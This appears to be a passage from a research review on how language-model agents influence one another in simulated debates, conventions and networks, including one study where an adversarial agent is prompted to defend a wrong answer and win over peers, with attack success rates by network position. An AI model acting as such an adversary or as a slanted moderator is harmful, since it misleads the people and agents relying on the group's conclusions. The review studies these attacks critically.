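The table gives results for six agents with equal attention. The last two columns give the stubborn agent's average weight in the beliefs of the other five.

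| Stubborn agent's position | Share of group average, ψ = 0.8 | Share of group average, ψ = 0.5 | Weight in others' beliefs, ψ = 0.8 | Weight in others' beliefs, ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fully connected group | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Edge of a star | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

If all six agents in the fully connected group behaved alike, each would have a 0.17 share of the influence. An agent that never updates has almost twice that share at ψ = 0.5 and more than three times as much at ψ = 0.8. Susceptibility (ψ) matters so much because it affects both how far agents move toward the stubborn agent and how far they move toward others it has already influenced.

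Abedini and colleagues call a consensus hijacked when the stubborn agent's share of the average exceeds one half. With six agents and equal attention, this happens once ψ exceeds 0.40 at the hub, 0.77 in the fully connected group and 0.87 at the edge. But whether the same final beliefs count as capture can depend on whether the group averages them or votes. In the fully connected group with ψ = 0.8, the five other agents start at 0 and settle at 0.44. If each agent votes for the nearer end of the scale, the stubborn agent loses five to one, although its share of the average is 0.54. If the others had started closer to the middle, they might well have voted with it.

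The formulas also suggest that the stubborn agent would have less influence if the other agents were less susceptible, gave it less attention or were more numerous. Abedini and colleagues tested all three changes as defences.

### Do language models follow the equations?

Abedini and colleagues ran debates with six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 3 14B. They used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and 100 from ToolBench, where the agents had to pick the right software tool for a request. Each group had one adversary and three, five or seven ordinary agents, and debated for ten rounds after giving its opening answers. The adversary had to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view. For example, when asked where to find a jellyfish that had not been captured, it had to argue for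 "store".

In every round, each agent gave an answer and assigned a probability to each of the five options. The researchers later fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen equations, which the agents never saw, by searching for the values of γ, α and *w* that best reproduced these probabilities. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in beliefs that the equations account for, where 1 is a perfect fit. Average R² ranged from 0.851 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.982 for Gemini 3 Flash.

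A flexible set of equations can fit data that it would not have predicted, so the researchers also estimated the parameters from the opening answers and the first seven rounds, then predicted the last three rounds. R² was lower but still between 0.766 and 0.968. Predictions improved when they re-estimated the parameters after each new round, which suggests that the agents' susceptibility or attention shifted somewhat during the debate.

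The adversary's position mattered about as much as the theory suggests. Using groups of six, the researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct ordinary agents that ended with a wrong answer. They counted only questions that every ordinary agent got right at the end of a debate without an adversary, so errors that would have occurred anyway don't inflate the rate. On average, the rate was 0.65 with the adversary at the hub, 0.33 in a fully connected group and 0.24 with the adversary at the edge. The order was the same across the six models, though some were much more vulnerable than others.

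These rates cannot be compared directly with the shares in the table above, because a share measures how far beliefs move, whereas the attack success rate counts answers that change. An agent's answer changes only when another option becomes more probable than its current one, so its beliefs can move steadily as adversaries are added while its answer stays the same until one more adversary changes it. This may also explain why Ko and colleagues saw accuracy fall so suddenly once adversaries were in the majority.

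The hub result partly reflects isolation. When the adversary is at the hub, the other five agents read only its messages, so none of them sees that the other four share its view. Few people would put a hardliner at the hub of a moral simulation, but many would use a moderator that summarises each round. If the participants see only the summaries, the moderator is the hub, and a moderator model that leans towards one side could shape the outcome more than any hardliner in the discussion.

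### How much of the fit comes from the prompts?

The close fit is less surprising given the prompts, in which Abedini and colleagues told the ordinary agents how agreeable to be. A highly agreeable agent had to shift its belief by 70–80% when a peer offered almost any reasoning, and by more if several peers agreed. A moderately agreeable one had to shift by 30–40% if a peer exposed a real gap in its reasoning, and by no more than 5–10% otherwise. The least agreeable had to keep exactly the same belief unless a peer logically refuted it.

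Instructing an agent to move a set part of the way towards a peer nearly restates the equations in words, so the good fit is weak evidence that models would behave this way with ordinary instructions, even though the agents did not always comply. Ministral 3 14B in particular struggled to keep to its assigned character.

Abedini and colleagues note that earlier studies often designed their simulations to match such equations. They cite *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents based on DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 largely followed both DeGroot's model and the Friedkin–Johnsen model, while Mistral Large agents fitted worst. The objection also applies to the study by Abedini and colleagues, though they argue that their equations describe how standard models form opinions when the simulation isn't designed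 to match them.

Abedini and colleagues' experiments, like those of Amayuelas and colleagues, do not isolate the effect of refusing to update. The adversary's basic instructions required it to explain why anyone who disagreed was wrong. The prompt for a highly persuasive agent added instructions to try to win over most of its peers and to argue harder whenever they resisted. The attack success rates therefore reflect the combined effects of stubbornness, argument and rhetoric. The equations can represent argument and rhetoric only as greater attention *w*.

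The beliefs are also self-reported, and a model that writes "0.8" need not assign that probability to the answer in any other sense. Predicting the last three rounds is also fairly easy if most beliefs have settled by then, and Abedini and colleagues say beliefs usually settle in under ten rounds. A forecast of no change might do well.

### What averaging leaves out

In the equations, a message's influence depends on who sent it and which position it supports, but not on its argument. So a stubborn agent that repeats one sentence has the same effect as one that raises a new objection each time, unless the researcher estimates a separate weight for each agent.

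Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested averaging more directly with eight open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. He gave each model a chat history in which it had apparently stated its confidence in a claim, followed by a peer's confidence in the same claim. He measured the model's revised confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the digits of its answer, instead of from a single written number. The 45 claims included true ones, popular falsehoods and open questions.

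An average always lies between the numbers that go into it, but 22–68% of revisions, depending on the model, fell outside the range between the model's own position and its peer's. Part of this was drift that occurred even without a peer, and only 4–38% of revisions went further than the drift could explain. When the two positions were far apart, 5–24% of revisions moved away from the peer. Attention shares cannot produce such a move because they are never negative. The Friedkin–Johnsen equations therefore cannot represent a citizen in a moral debate whom the hardliner repels.

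The wording of the peer's message also changed its influence on most of the models. In simulations based on these measurements, groups that differed only in wording ended with very different average confidence. For Qwen2.5 3B, it was 0.61 with hedged messages and 0.30 with assertive ones.

Dhayalkar concludes that the shape of the network hardly matters. In his groups of twelve agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. This seems to contradict the hub result, but these groups had no stubborn agent that could gain influence from a central position. In his simulations of 10,000 agents, small committed minorities mostly prevented agreement instead of bringing the others over, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. His models are also much smaller than most of those Abedini and colleagues used,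 and he notes that the findings may not hold for larger ones.

The equations may also misdescribe how influence persists. They assume that an agent carries a belief from round to round and that each message shifts it a little. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), which measured how agents' outputs become similar, suggests that influence comes only from what is in the current prompt. If so, a stubborn agent may gain its influence because the program pastes its position into every new prompt. It might lose most of that influence once its messages stop appearing, whereas in the equations the other agents' beliefs would stay partly shifted.

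### When the group drifts towards the model's own opinion

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested DeGroot's model on topics that people dispute, including euthanasia, veganism and gene editing. Twenty agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, started out for, against or neutral on a topic and exchanged messages for 80 rounds. The prompts set the weight each agent should give its own previous opinion at 80% for self-confident agents and 60% for open-minded ones. A second language model scored every message on a scale from against to for.

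The agents usually came close to agreement, at about the speed the theory predicts for each network, but not on the opinion it predicts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.32. With final opinions sorted into for, neutral and against, DeGroot's model was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The final opinion depended much more on the topic than on where the agents began. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could end up against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards favouring it.

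Abedini and colleagues suggest that DeGroot's model fails because it has no attachment to starting beliefs, and that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits because it does. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, put this explanation to the test on climate change, vaccines and gun control. They ran networks of 30 agents with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and compared how well different equations predicted new runs. The Friedkin–Johnsen model did hardly better than DeGroot's. Prediction improved much more when the researchers added a pull towards one fixed opinion that all the agents shared:

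$$z_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\, z_i(t) + \lambda_{\text{neigh}}\, \bar z_i(t) + \lambda_0\, z_i(0) + \lambda_b\, b$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the agent's opinion from −1 to 1, *z̄*ᵢ is the average opinion of the agents it hears, and *b* is the shared opinion. The four weights λ add up to 1. Adding the last term cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Its weight ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, while the weight of the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. The researchers warn that this term may capture effects of the prompts or of how they measured opinions, as well as the views that a model acquired in training.

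Mathematically, the shared opinion works like an invisible stubborn participant whom everyone hears in every round. In the school debate, the citizens could end up near the language model's own view of religious education with little influence from the hardliner. If he argues for the side the model already favours, he will seem far more persuasive than he is.

This may also explain why attachment to starting beliefs seemed important to Abedini and colleagues but not to Probine and colleagues. On a CommonsenseQA question, an agent's opening answer is usually the model's own, so attachment to that answer and a pull towards the model's opinion have the same effect. When a researcher assigns a simulated citizen a view that the model doesn't share, the effects differ. The pull towards the model's opinion then seemed stronger, even though the prompts kept reminding the agents of their assigned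 stances. Such reminders did keep Jang and colleagues' agents from changing their stances, so they can work in other settings.

Small distortions in communication may add to the drift. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that each of four models distorted the strength of opinions differently. For example, the GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, while Llama 4 Scout shifted them all downwards. In groups where agents only averaged opinions, lopsided distortions built up into a confident but wrong consensus. Attachment to starting beliefs prevented most of this effect.

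The fitted weights also roughly indicate how susceptible agents are on contested topics. Dividing λ_neigh by 1 − λ_self gives a value equivalent to ψ. For the nine combinations of model and topic that Probine and colleagues report, this value ranges from about 0.01 for Llama 3.1 on gun control to 0.49 for Gemma 3 on the same topic. Even at 0.49, a lone hardliner who receives a fifth of everyone's attention would have a weight of only about 0.16 in the others' final beliefs. Probine and colleagues didn't include a hardliner, and one who argued forcefully might attract more than a fifth of the attention. But on this evidence, the ψ = 0.5 columns in the table are a more realistic guide to a moral debate than the ψ = 0.8 columns.

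### Measuring the pull in a moral debate

A researcher can estimate a hardliner's pull without an answer key, using a graded measure of each citizen's position and a comparison run without him. The hardliner's weight in the citizens' beliefs is then

$$q = \frac{\bar b_{\text{with}} - \bar b_{\text{without}}}{s_a - \bar b_{\text{without}}}$$

where the two values of *b̄* are the citizens' average final positions with and without him, and *s*ₐ is his own position. Suppose average support for cancelling the lessons ends at 0.30 without the hardliner and at 0.51 with him, and he stays at 1. Then *q* is 0.21/0.70, or 0.30. If the equations hold, this remains correct when part of the pull comes from the model's own opinion, because that pull is present in both runs.

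In a fully connected group, the researcher can also calculate susceptibility from the final positions, using ψ = *q* / (*w* + *q*(1 − *w*)). In the example, ψ is 0.68 if the six agents receive equal attention, but 0.52 if the citizens gave the hardliner 40% of their attention. The researcher therefore can't tell from the final positions alone whether the citizens yield easily to anyone or find this one man hard to ignore. To find out, the researcher could give the hardliner's position to a milder participant and see whether the effect shrinks.

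A single scale also leaves out much of what people do in a moral discussion. If one parent wants to keep the lessons and the hardliner wants to cancel them, a compromise can only appear in the equations as a point between those two positions. The group might instead decide to keep the lessons but let parents inspect the materials, or to invite speakers from each religion. Such a proposal could appear as a step towards the hardliner on a measure of average support, even if he rejects it and the citizens adopt it for their own reasons.

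## How many committed agents does it take to move a large population?

A single committed agent can address everyone in a group of six, but may never meet most of the agents in a population of a hundred. Two kinds of experiment test what a small committed group can do in a large population. In the first, agents try to coordinate on an arbitrary convention, such as a name for an object, while the committed group always uses a rival one. How large the committed group must be to win over the population varies enormously. In the second, agents hold opinions about matters such as elections or vaccines, and the committed group argues for one extreme. In one such experiment, the population moved just as far with one extremist as with ten.

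### How a convention tips

The naming game is a simple model of how conventions form. In each round, a program pairs the participants at random, and the two members of each pair simultaneously choose a name for the same object. They gain if the names match and lose if they differ. Nobody is rewarded for agreement across the whole group, yet one name usually takes over. A researcher can then add committed participants who always use the same alternative name, whatever their partners do. The critical mass is the smallest committed share of the population that makes the rest switch to that name.

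The threshold can be sharp because each convert exposes others to the new name. Suppose each ordinary participant remembers the names their last 12 partners used and chooses the more common one, tossing a coin to break ties. If 20% of the population is committed to the new name, about 1% of the ordinary participants will have met enough committed ones to switch. These converts make the new name slightly more common, but their share levels off at under 2%. If 25% is committed, about 3% switch at first, then 5%, then 7%, and the share grows until nearly everyone has switched.

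Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used a model of this kind and found a critical mass of 24.3% in large populations. They also tested it on 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30, paid for giving the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers brought in confederates who insisted on another. In the five groups with fewer than 25% confederates, only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25–31%, most of the other participants adopted it. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name took over only in the group with one more.

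The model fits these results well, but the researchers had set its memory length using the participants' behaviour. They also warn that 25% is not a universal figure. Longer memories raise the threshold, and people outside the laboratory may be emotionally attached to what they already do. The participants had no such attachment and lost money whenever they failed to match.

### Conventions among language models

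Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the people with copies of a language model. Each agent's prompt listed the results of its last few rounds and asked which name a player should choose next, given that a match earned 100 points and a mismatch lost 50. The prompt did not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 agents that began with no agreed name still settled on a single one, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

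The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one of two names, Q or M, and added agents committed to the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each name. M is the "stronger" name, meaning that populations adopted it more often when they could choose freely.

| Model | Population | To overturn the stronger name | To overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
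| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human figure. Llama 2 populations switched from the stronger name only when a majority, two thirds of the agents, were committed to the other. Ashery and colleagues first released these results in 2024, and all four models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Each condition was also run only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. The finding that the threshold depends on both the model and the pair of names has held up better than any particular value.

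The zero in the table means that Llama 3.1 populations that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. If a researcher had added one agent committed to M, that agent would have appeared to win over the whole population, even though the population would have switched anyway.

Nothing in the rules favours M, and a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory of earlier rounds chose each name about half the time. The preference for M came from how agents responded to mixed experiences. After an agent had played M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, it chose M next with a probability of 0.85. After the same failures in the opposite order, it chose Q with a probability of only 0.45. This lean towards M makes it more common in the agents' memories, and all 40 of the Llama 3.1 populations that started with no history ended on M. Asking each agent for its view before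 a discussion may therefore not reveal which way the group will drift.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that such results could reflect descriptions of the naming game in the models' training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that a model can recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally, and that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models. Ashery and colleagues had also found collective biases when they rewrote the prompt and used random strings as names. Familiarity with the game might explain why a population converges, but it hardly explains why overturning the convention takes six agents for one letter and one agent for another.

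*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, September 2026) extended this work to four open models and sets of up to eight competing words. Thresholds again depended on the model and on which word was replacing which, and also on population size until the population was fairly large. In one case with a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. These figures come from equations describing the agents' choices, which the researchers checked against simulations.

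Because thresholds vary so much between pairs of words, a committed group can sometimes succeed with fewer agents by first moving the population to a third word and then to its goal. However, fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word reduced the total commitment needed. A third word could also lower the threshold without anybody promoting it. If something similar happens with moral options, adding a compromise to the list of choices could change a committed group's influence, even if nobody argues for the compromise.

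These thresholds describe particular models and are a poor basis for estimating what a committed minority of people could do. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) similarly cites assessments that language-model agents behave inconsistently in social simulations, and uses agents with simple explicit rules instead.

### Extremists among agents with opinions

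The agents in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) face situations they can have views about, unlike the names in a naming game. The paper's framework, EXAM, places a few extremists among 104 agents, each linked to about six others. The ordinary agents have personas that specify traits such as age, income and personality. The four scenarios are a congressional election, a financial crisis, a local epidemic and a repeated game of cooperation.

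In the first three, agents rate their attitudes from 1 to 7, for example how willing they are to withdraw their bank deposits. The extremists' prompt fixes their ratings at one end of each scale and tells them to be loud, emotionally intense and eager to recruit. Their message spreads from neighbour to neighbour. In each round, an ordinary agent reads what has reached it, gives its ratings and writes a diary entry that goes into its next prompt. The run ends after five rounds, or earlier if the ratings settle.

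Chen and colleagues measure the population's drift towards the extremists on question *k* as

$$\Delta_k = \sigma_k\left(\bar x_k^{(T)} - \bar x_k^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here *x̄*ₖ^(T) is the average rating in the final round, and *x̄*ₖ^ref is the average in a survey taken before the agents interact. The sign σₖ is +1 if the extremists' rating is 7 and −1 if it is 1, so a positive drift always means movement towards their rating. The table gives the drift in the election scenario, averaged over six questions, with five extremists in the population.

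| Model | All agents, after round 1 | All agents, final | Ordinary agents only, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

These are large movements. The agents' starting positions allowed a drift of at most about 4.1 points, and three of the models covered roughly 70% of that distance. Willingness to share an unverified post about election fraud averaged 1.8 in the opening survey and ended at 4.9 among the GPT-5.5 agents. The extremists' own fixed ratings account for only about 0.2 of the drift.

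Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have resisted the extremists, although its agents moved almost as far as the others in the first round. Their drift fell to 1.15 in the second round and to 0.90 by the fifth. Chen and colleagues found no refusals or disclaimers that might explain the decline, and its cause remains unclear. If the experiment had stopped after one round, all four models would have seemed about equally easy to move.

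### Why would ten extremists do no more than one?

In their simulated financial crisis, Chen and colleagues varied the number of extremists and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for every agent. The extremists urged people to withdraw their savings, sell their investments and spread warnings of collapse. Average drift across the four reported questions was 2.80 points with one extremist, 2.83 with five and 2.83 with ten. The corresponding figures for the ordinary agents alone were 2.79, 2.80 and 2.76.

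In EXAM, the ordinary agents covered about 80% of the distance to the extremists' ratings regardless of how many extremists there were. Classical theories of opinion change predict that the number matters. In the models of zealots that *Opinion Dynamics* reviews, the number of zealots affects both where a population ends up and how long it takes to get there. The Friedkin–Johnsen equations, which worked fairly well for small groups, also predict that more stubborn agents would have much more influence. If all 104 agents listened equally to one another with a susceptibility of 0.8, one stubborn agent would have a weight of about 0.04 in the ordinary agents' final beliefs, and ten would have a combined weight of about 0.28.

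One possible explanation is that the extremists' message reached everyone anyway. An agent that received it could pass it on for the rest of the run, so one source might eventually reach the whole network. The early rounds fit this explanation, as the three conditions differed by up to 0.21 points after the first round but by only 0.03 after the fifth.

The epidemic scenario offers some further support. When agents spread the message permanently, it made almost no difference whether the five extremists were scattered at random, clustered together or placed at the best-connected points. When agents could stop spreading it, the drift was 3.15 with random placement and 3.66 with the best-connected placement. The number of extremists might likewise matter more in a financial crisis scenario if agents could stop spreading the message, but Chen and colleagues varied the number only under permanent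 spreading. It is also unexplained why the drift is larger when some agents stop spreading the message.

The scale may also hide some differences. The greatest possible drift in the financial crisis was about 3.4 points, and one extremist caused so much of it that ten could add little. With one or five extremists, the ratings were still changing when the runs stopped after five rounds.

The flat response could also mean that the extremists had little to do with the drift. The scenario is alarming, with mortgage defaults, hidden losses at financial institutions and tightening credit. Agents that think about it for five rounds and reread their own worried diaries might want to withdraw their savings even without the extremists' encouragement. The drift would then be much the same with one extremist, ten or none.

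### What would have happened without them?

The results with one, five and ten extremists can't rule this out, because none of the opinion scenarios has a run in which the agents go through the rounds without extremists. Chen and colleagues report a condition with zero extremists, but it is the survey taken before any interaction. Their appendices add round-by-round results and separate the ordinary agents' ratings from the extremists', but they don't include a run without extremists for these scenarios either.

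The presence of extremists is also not the only difference between the survey and the later rounds. In the survey, the example prompt for an ordinary agent contains only a persona and the questions. During the rounds, the agent also reads a description of its social environment, anything it has received from others, and its own diary. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole change in ratings since the survey to the extremists, which is correct only if the ratings would have stayed the same without them.

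The change that they measured is the sum of two parts:

$$\bar x_{\text{with}} - \bar x_{\text{start}} = \left(\bar x_{\text{without}} - \bar x_{\text{start}}\right) + \left(\bar x_{\text{with}} - \bar x_{\text{without}}\right)$$

Part of the change is drift that would have occurred anyway, and only the rest is due to the extremists. In the financial crisis case, the ordinary agents' average rose from 3.58 to 6.37 with one extremist. The extremist would have contributed 0.17 points of that rise if a run without it had ended at 6.20, but 2.77 points if that run had ended at 3.60. The published results are compatible with both.

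Small distortions can cause large drift even without stubborn agents. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, groups without stubborn agents started with an average opinion of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average stayed there with GPT-5.4, but ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout.

A tiny bias is enough for this if it always points the same way. Dhayalkar shows that if each exchange moves the population's average *m* by a small positive amount *b*, then after *T* exchanges

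$$m(T) = \min\{1,\ m(0) + Tb\}$$

With a bias of 0.01 per exchange, a population that starts at 0.5 reaches 1 after 50 exchanges, and one that starts lower still reaches 1 but takes longer. With four of the eight models, the simulated populations became confident in false claims.

EXAM's extremists probably had some effect. In the epidemic scenario, ordinary agents began fairly willing to be vaccinated, wear masks and follow public-health rules, and moved about three points towards refusing. With randomly placed extremists and permanent spreading, average willingness to be vaccinated fell from 5.3 to 2.3. News of an outbreak is unlikely to cause that change on its own, and the extremists were arguing for it. The effect of their placement also suggests that their message mattered. Their influence is least certain in the financial crisis scenario, where events pushed opinion in the same direction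 as the extremists did. That was also the only scenario in which Chen and colleagues varied the number of extremists.

A comparison run for EXAM would keep the scenario, personas, diaries and number of rounds, but leave out the extremists. Nothing would then spread through the network, because the extremists are the original source of the message. A second run could replace them with moderates who spread a calmer message. If the moderates moved the population as far as the extremists did, the cause would be exposure to any message, rather than its extremity or the extremists' refusal to change their minds. Both comparisons would need several runs, because Chen and colleagues took only one initial survey and did not estimate how much the answers would vary if it were repeated.

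### The one scenario with a baseline

Chen and colleagues did include a proper comparison in their fourth scenario, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which they ran with and without extremists whose prompt told them to exploit trust and never forgive. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent played its neighbours for five rounds.

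The share of all choices that were cooperative fell from 95.4% without extremists to 83.0% with them for GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash populations, the average payoff was more than 30% lower with extremists. The same population also played all five rounds without extremists, so the comparison largely rules out the game itself as the cause of these drops.

The drop in the cooperation rate overstates the extremists' influence on the other agents because it includes the extremists' own choices. If the five extremists among the 104 agents always defect and the other 99 cooperate as often as before, the GPT-5.5 rate falls from 0.954 to 0.954 × 99/104 = 0.908. Assuming the extremists played an average number of games, their own defections account for 4.6 of the 12.4 percentage points lost, and changes in the other agents' behavior account for the remaining 7.8.

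Self-defence probably explains some of those 7.8 points. The agents knew which neighbour they were playing and remembered how it had behaved. If each ordinary agent had cooperated once with an extremist neighbour and then defected against it, this would explain almost half of the points. The rest would come from ordinary agents becoming less cooperative with one another, or more willing to exploit one another. A researcher could check this by counting only games between two ordinary agents.

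The baseline makes this the strongest causal evidence in EXAM, but it shows little about persuasion because the players exchanged no arguments. They saw only earlier choices and payoffs, so an extremist could influence them only by lowering the payoff from cooperating.

### From conventions and opinions to moral norms

Ye and Zino (2024) point out in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* that the value of following a moral norm, like that of following a convention, depends largely on how many others do. Both can therefore last for a long time and then change quickly. Their example is footbinding in China, where women with unbound feet were at a disadvantage in marriage. The practice survived official attempts to abolish it, which began in 1665, then disappeared from northern and central China within about 30 years in the early twentieth century.

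But footbinding was also harmful, so someone could object to it even when every family in the village practised it, and nobody can object in that way to calling an object M. The alternatives in a convention such as spelling are roughly equivalent, whereas people often enforce norms by punishing those who break them. In the naming game, an agent has no reason to resist a new name once enough partners use it, and adopting it wrongs nobody, but a parent who gives in to the hardliner because he has enough supporters may be abandoning her child's interests.

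This difference makes it unsafe to apply a critical-mass threshold to the school debate. Two hardliners among six agents make up a third of the group, which is above the 25% threshold in the human experiments. But the participants in those experiments earned money for matching their partners, while the other four citizens in the debate get nothing for agreeing and have reasons to refuse. The threshold fits better where people must coordinate, for example if the school lets each family choose and parents don't want their child to be the only one left out of a lesson.

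Flint and colleagues also note that their competing words were equally good, while real alternatives differ in value. They cite research on female genital cutting in Somalia, which asked whether an intermediate practice could help people move away from a harmful norm, even though it might itself become entrenched. The easiest way to change a moral norm may therefore involve a practice that people should not accept, and knowing the critical mass would not reveal this.

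Opinions come closer to moral norms in other ways. EXAM's agents rate substantive claims, and some of the questions involve duties to others, such as whether to wear a mask during an outbreak. An agent could in principle give a reason for its rating and reject a bad argument. But each agent gives its own rating, and the agents don't have to find a rule they could all accept or justify the result to those who would have to live under it. A rise in their average rating from 3.6 to 6.4 is therefore not a collective decision.

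## When an agent gives way, has it been persuaded?

Suppose the parent in the school debate wants to keep the lessons in round one but cancel them in round three. She may have read a good reason for cancelling, or she may have followed two other citizens who had already sided with the hardliner. The model playing her may be unstable and often give different answers when asked the same question twice. Or it may write the group's answer while still internally representing whatever led to its first answer. The transcript can look the same in all four cases, but only a change made for a good reason shows that the deliberation worked.

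### Asking again without the group

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* separates instability from peer influence by asking each agent the same question again with and without its peers' responses. Five copies of GPT-4o, each working alone, first answered questions from MMLU-Pro. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy then answered again in three separate calls. It saw nothing from its peers in one, only their answers in another, and their answers and reasoning in the third. This gives 5,200 agent-question pairs.

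| Response pattern | Likely cause | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed when asked again alone | Instability | 37.0% |
| Held alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing answers only | The peers' answers | 18.5% |
| Held in both cases, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | The peers' reasoning | 9.4% |
| Never changed | None | 32.4% |

The other 2.8% followed different patterns. Of the agents that kept their answer when alone, 29.3% adopted a peer's answer without seeing any reason for it.

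The 37% is high partly because identical copies had already disagreed on these questions. The rate also varies by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, and with the wording of the request. On a harder set of questions, telling GPT-4o to answer again changed 8.8% of its answers, while telling it to reconsider changed 16.7%. An agent that keeps its answer once might still change it on another try, so instability probably also explains some of the changes that the table attributes to peers.

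Following peers' answers isn't always a mistake on factual questions, because a peer's answer is some evidence of the truth. Of the 960 changes in the second row, 349 corrected an error and 295 introduced one. This defence is weaker on moral questions. If four neighbours want the lessons cancelled, the parent learns something about her neighbourhood but much less about whether cancelling them is right.

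Peer verdicts that carry no evidence give a purer test of whether agents yield to numbers alone. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) had seven different models judge whether pieces of code were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. In a matched comparison, having the models reconsider alone produced 79.6% of this rise, and showing them their peers' verdicts without reasoning produced 91.5%. Full debate, which included the reasoning, raised unanimity only 4.3 percentage points further than the verdicts alone. When the models saw random verdicts instead, 89.5% of the resulting changes in their answers were towards the random majority.

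The judges changed about the same number of verdicts in all of these conditions. So instability may explain why many verdicts changed at all, while the displayed majority steered them in one direction. These figures describe the easier cases, because Shu had to drop many pieces of code for which a judge gave no readable verdict, and the judges disagreed about those more often than about the rest.

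### Do the reasons do any work?

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found a larger role for reasoning. They used three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. In each debate, three copies of the same model discussed a question from a set of 2,400, a third of which were about values and moral judgment. They also showed an agent either a peer's final answer or only its reasoning, and measured how far each shifted the agent's preference towards the peer's answer. On the values questions, reasoning accounted for 66–70% of the two effects combined, depending on the model.

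This doesn't necessarily conflict with Shu's result. Reasoning usually reveals which answer it supports, even without the final line, so its effect includes some of the answer's. Shu measured only what reasoning added after the judges had seen the verdicts.

Bad reasoning can also influence an agent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested this on 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. A single peer gave a wrong answer along with either an assertion that it was correct, generic text that didn't help answer the question, or a plausible but mistaken explanation.

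| Model | Assertion | Generic text | Plausible wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.8% | 11.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 37.8% | 36.4% | 54.4% |

The percentages show how often the model adopted the wrong answer. A relevant explanation misled all three models more often than empty text did. In the study's main experiment, peers' reasoning was the likely cause of 487 changes. Of these, 30% were from a wrong answer to the right one and 34% were from the right answer to a wrong one.

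An agent's explanation is a poor guide to why it changed its answer. Batra and colleagues stopped agents after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, 49–65% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 13–35% without peers. In Qwen3.5-9B's debates on moral trade-offs, about three quarters did. The peers' arguments may still have caused these changes, since the agents had read them. But when a simulated parent writes two paragraphs on why she now wants to cancel the lessons, the model may have chosen that answer before writing them.

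### How split groups become unanimous

The difference between debating and reflecting alone becomes large over longer debates. Batra and colleagues ran twelve rounds of each on 600 of their questions. In the reflection rounds, each agent saw only its own previous response. Among groups that began with some disagreement, 94–99% were unanimous by round twelve of the debate, compared with about 36% after reflection.

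The agreement usually formed around the answer that had the most support at the start. In separate three-round debates, among groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, 73–83% settled on the initial majority's answer. For two of the three models, this share was almost the same whether that answer was right or wrong.

Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent opinions such a group contains:

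$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

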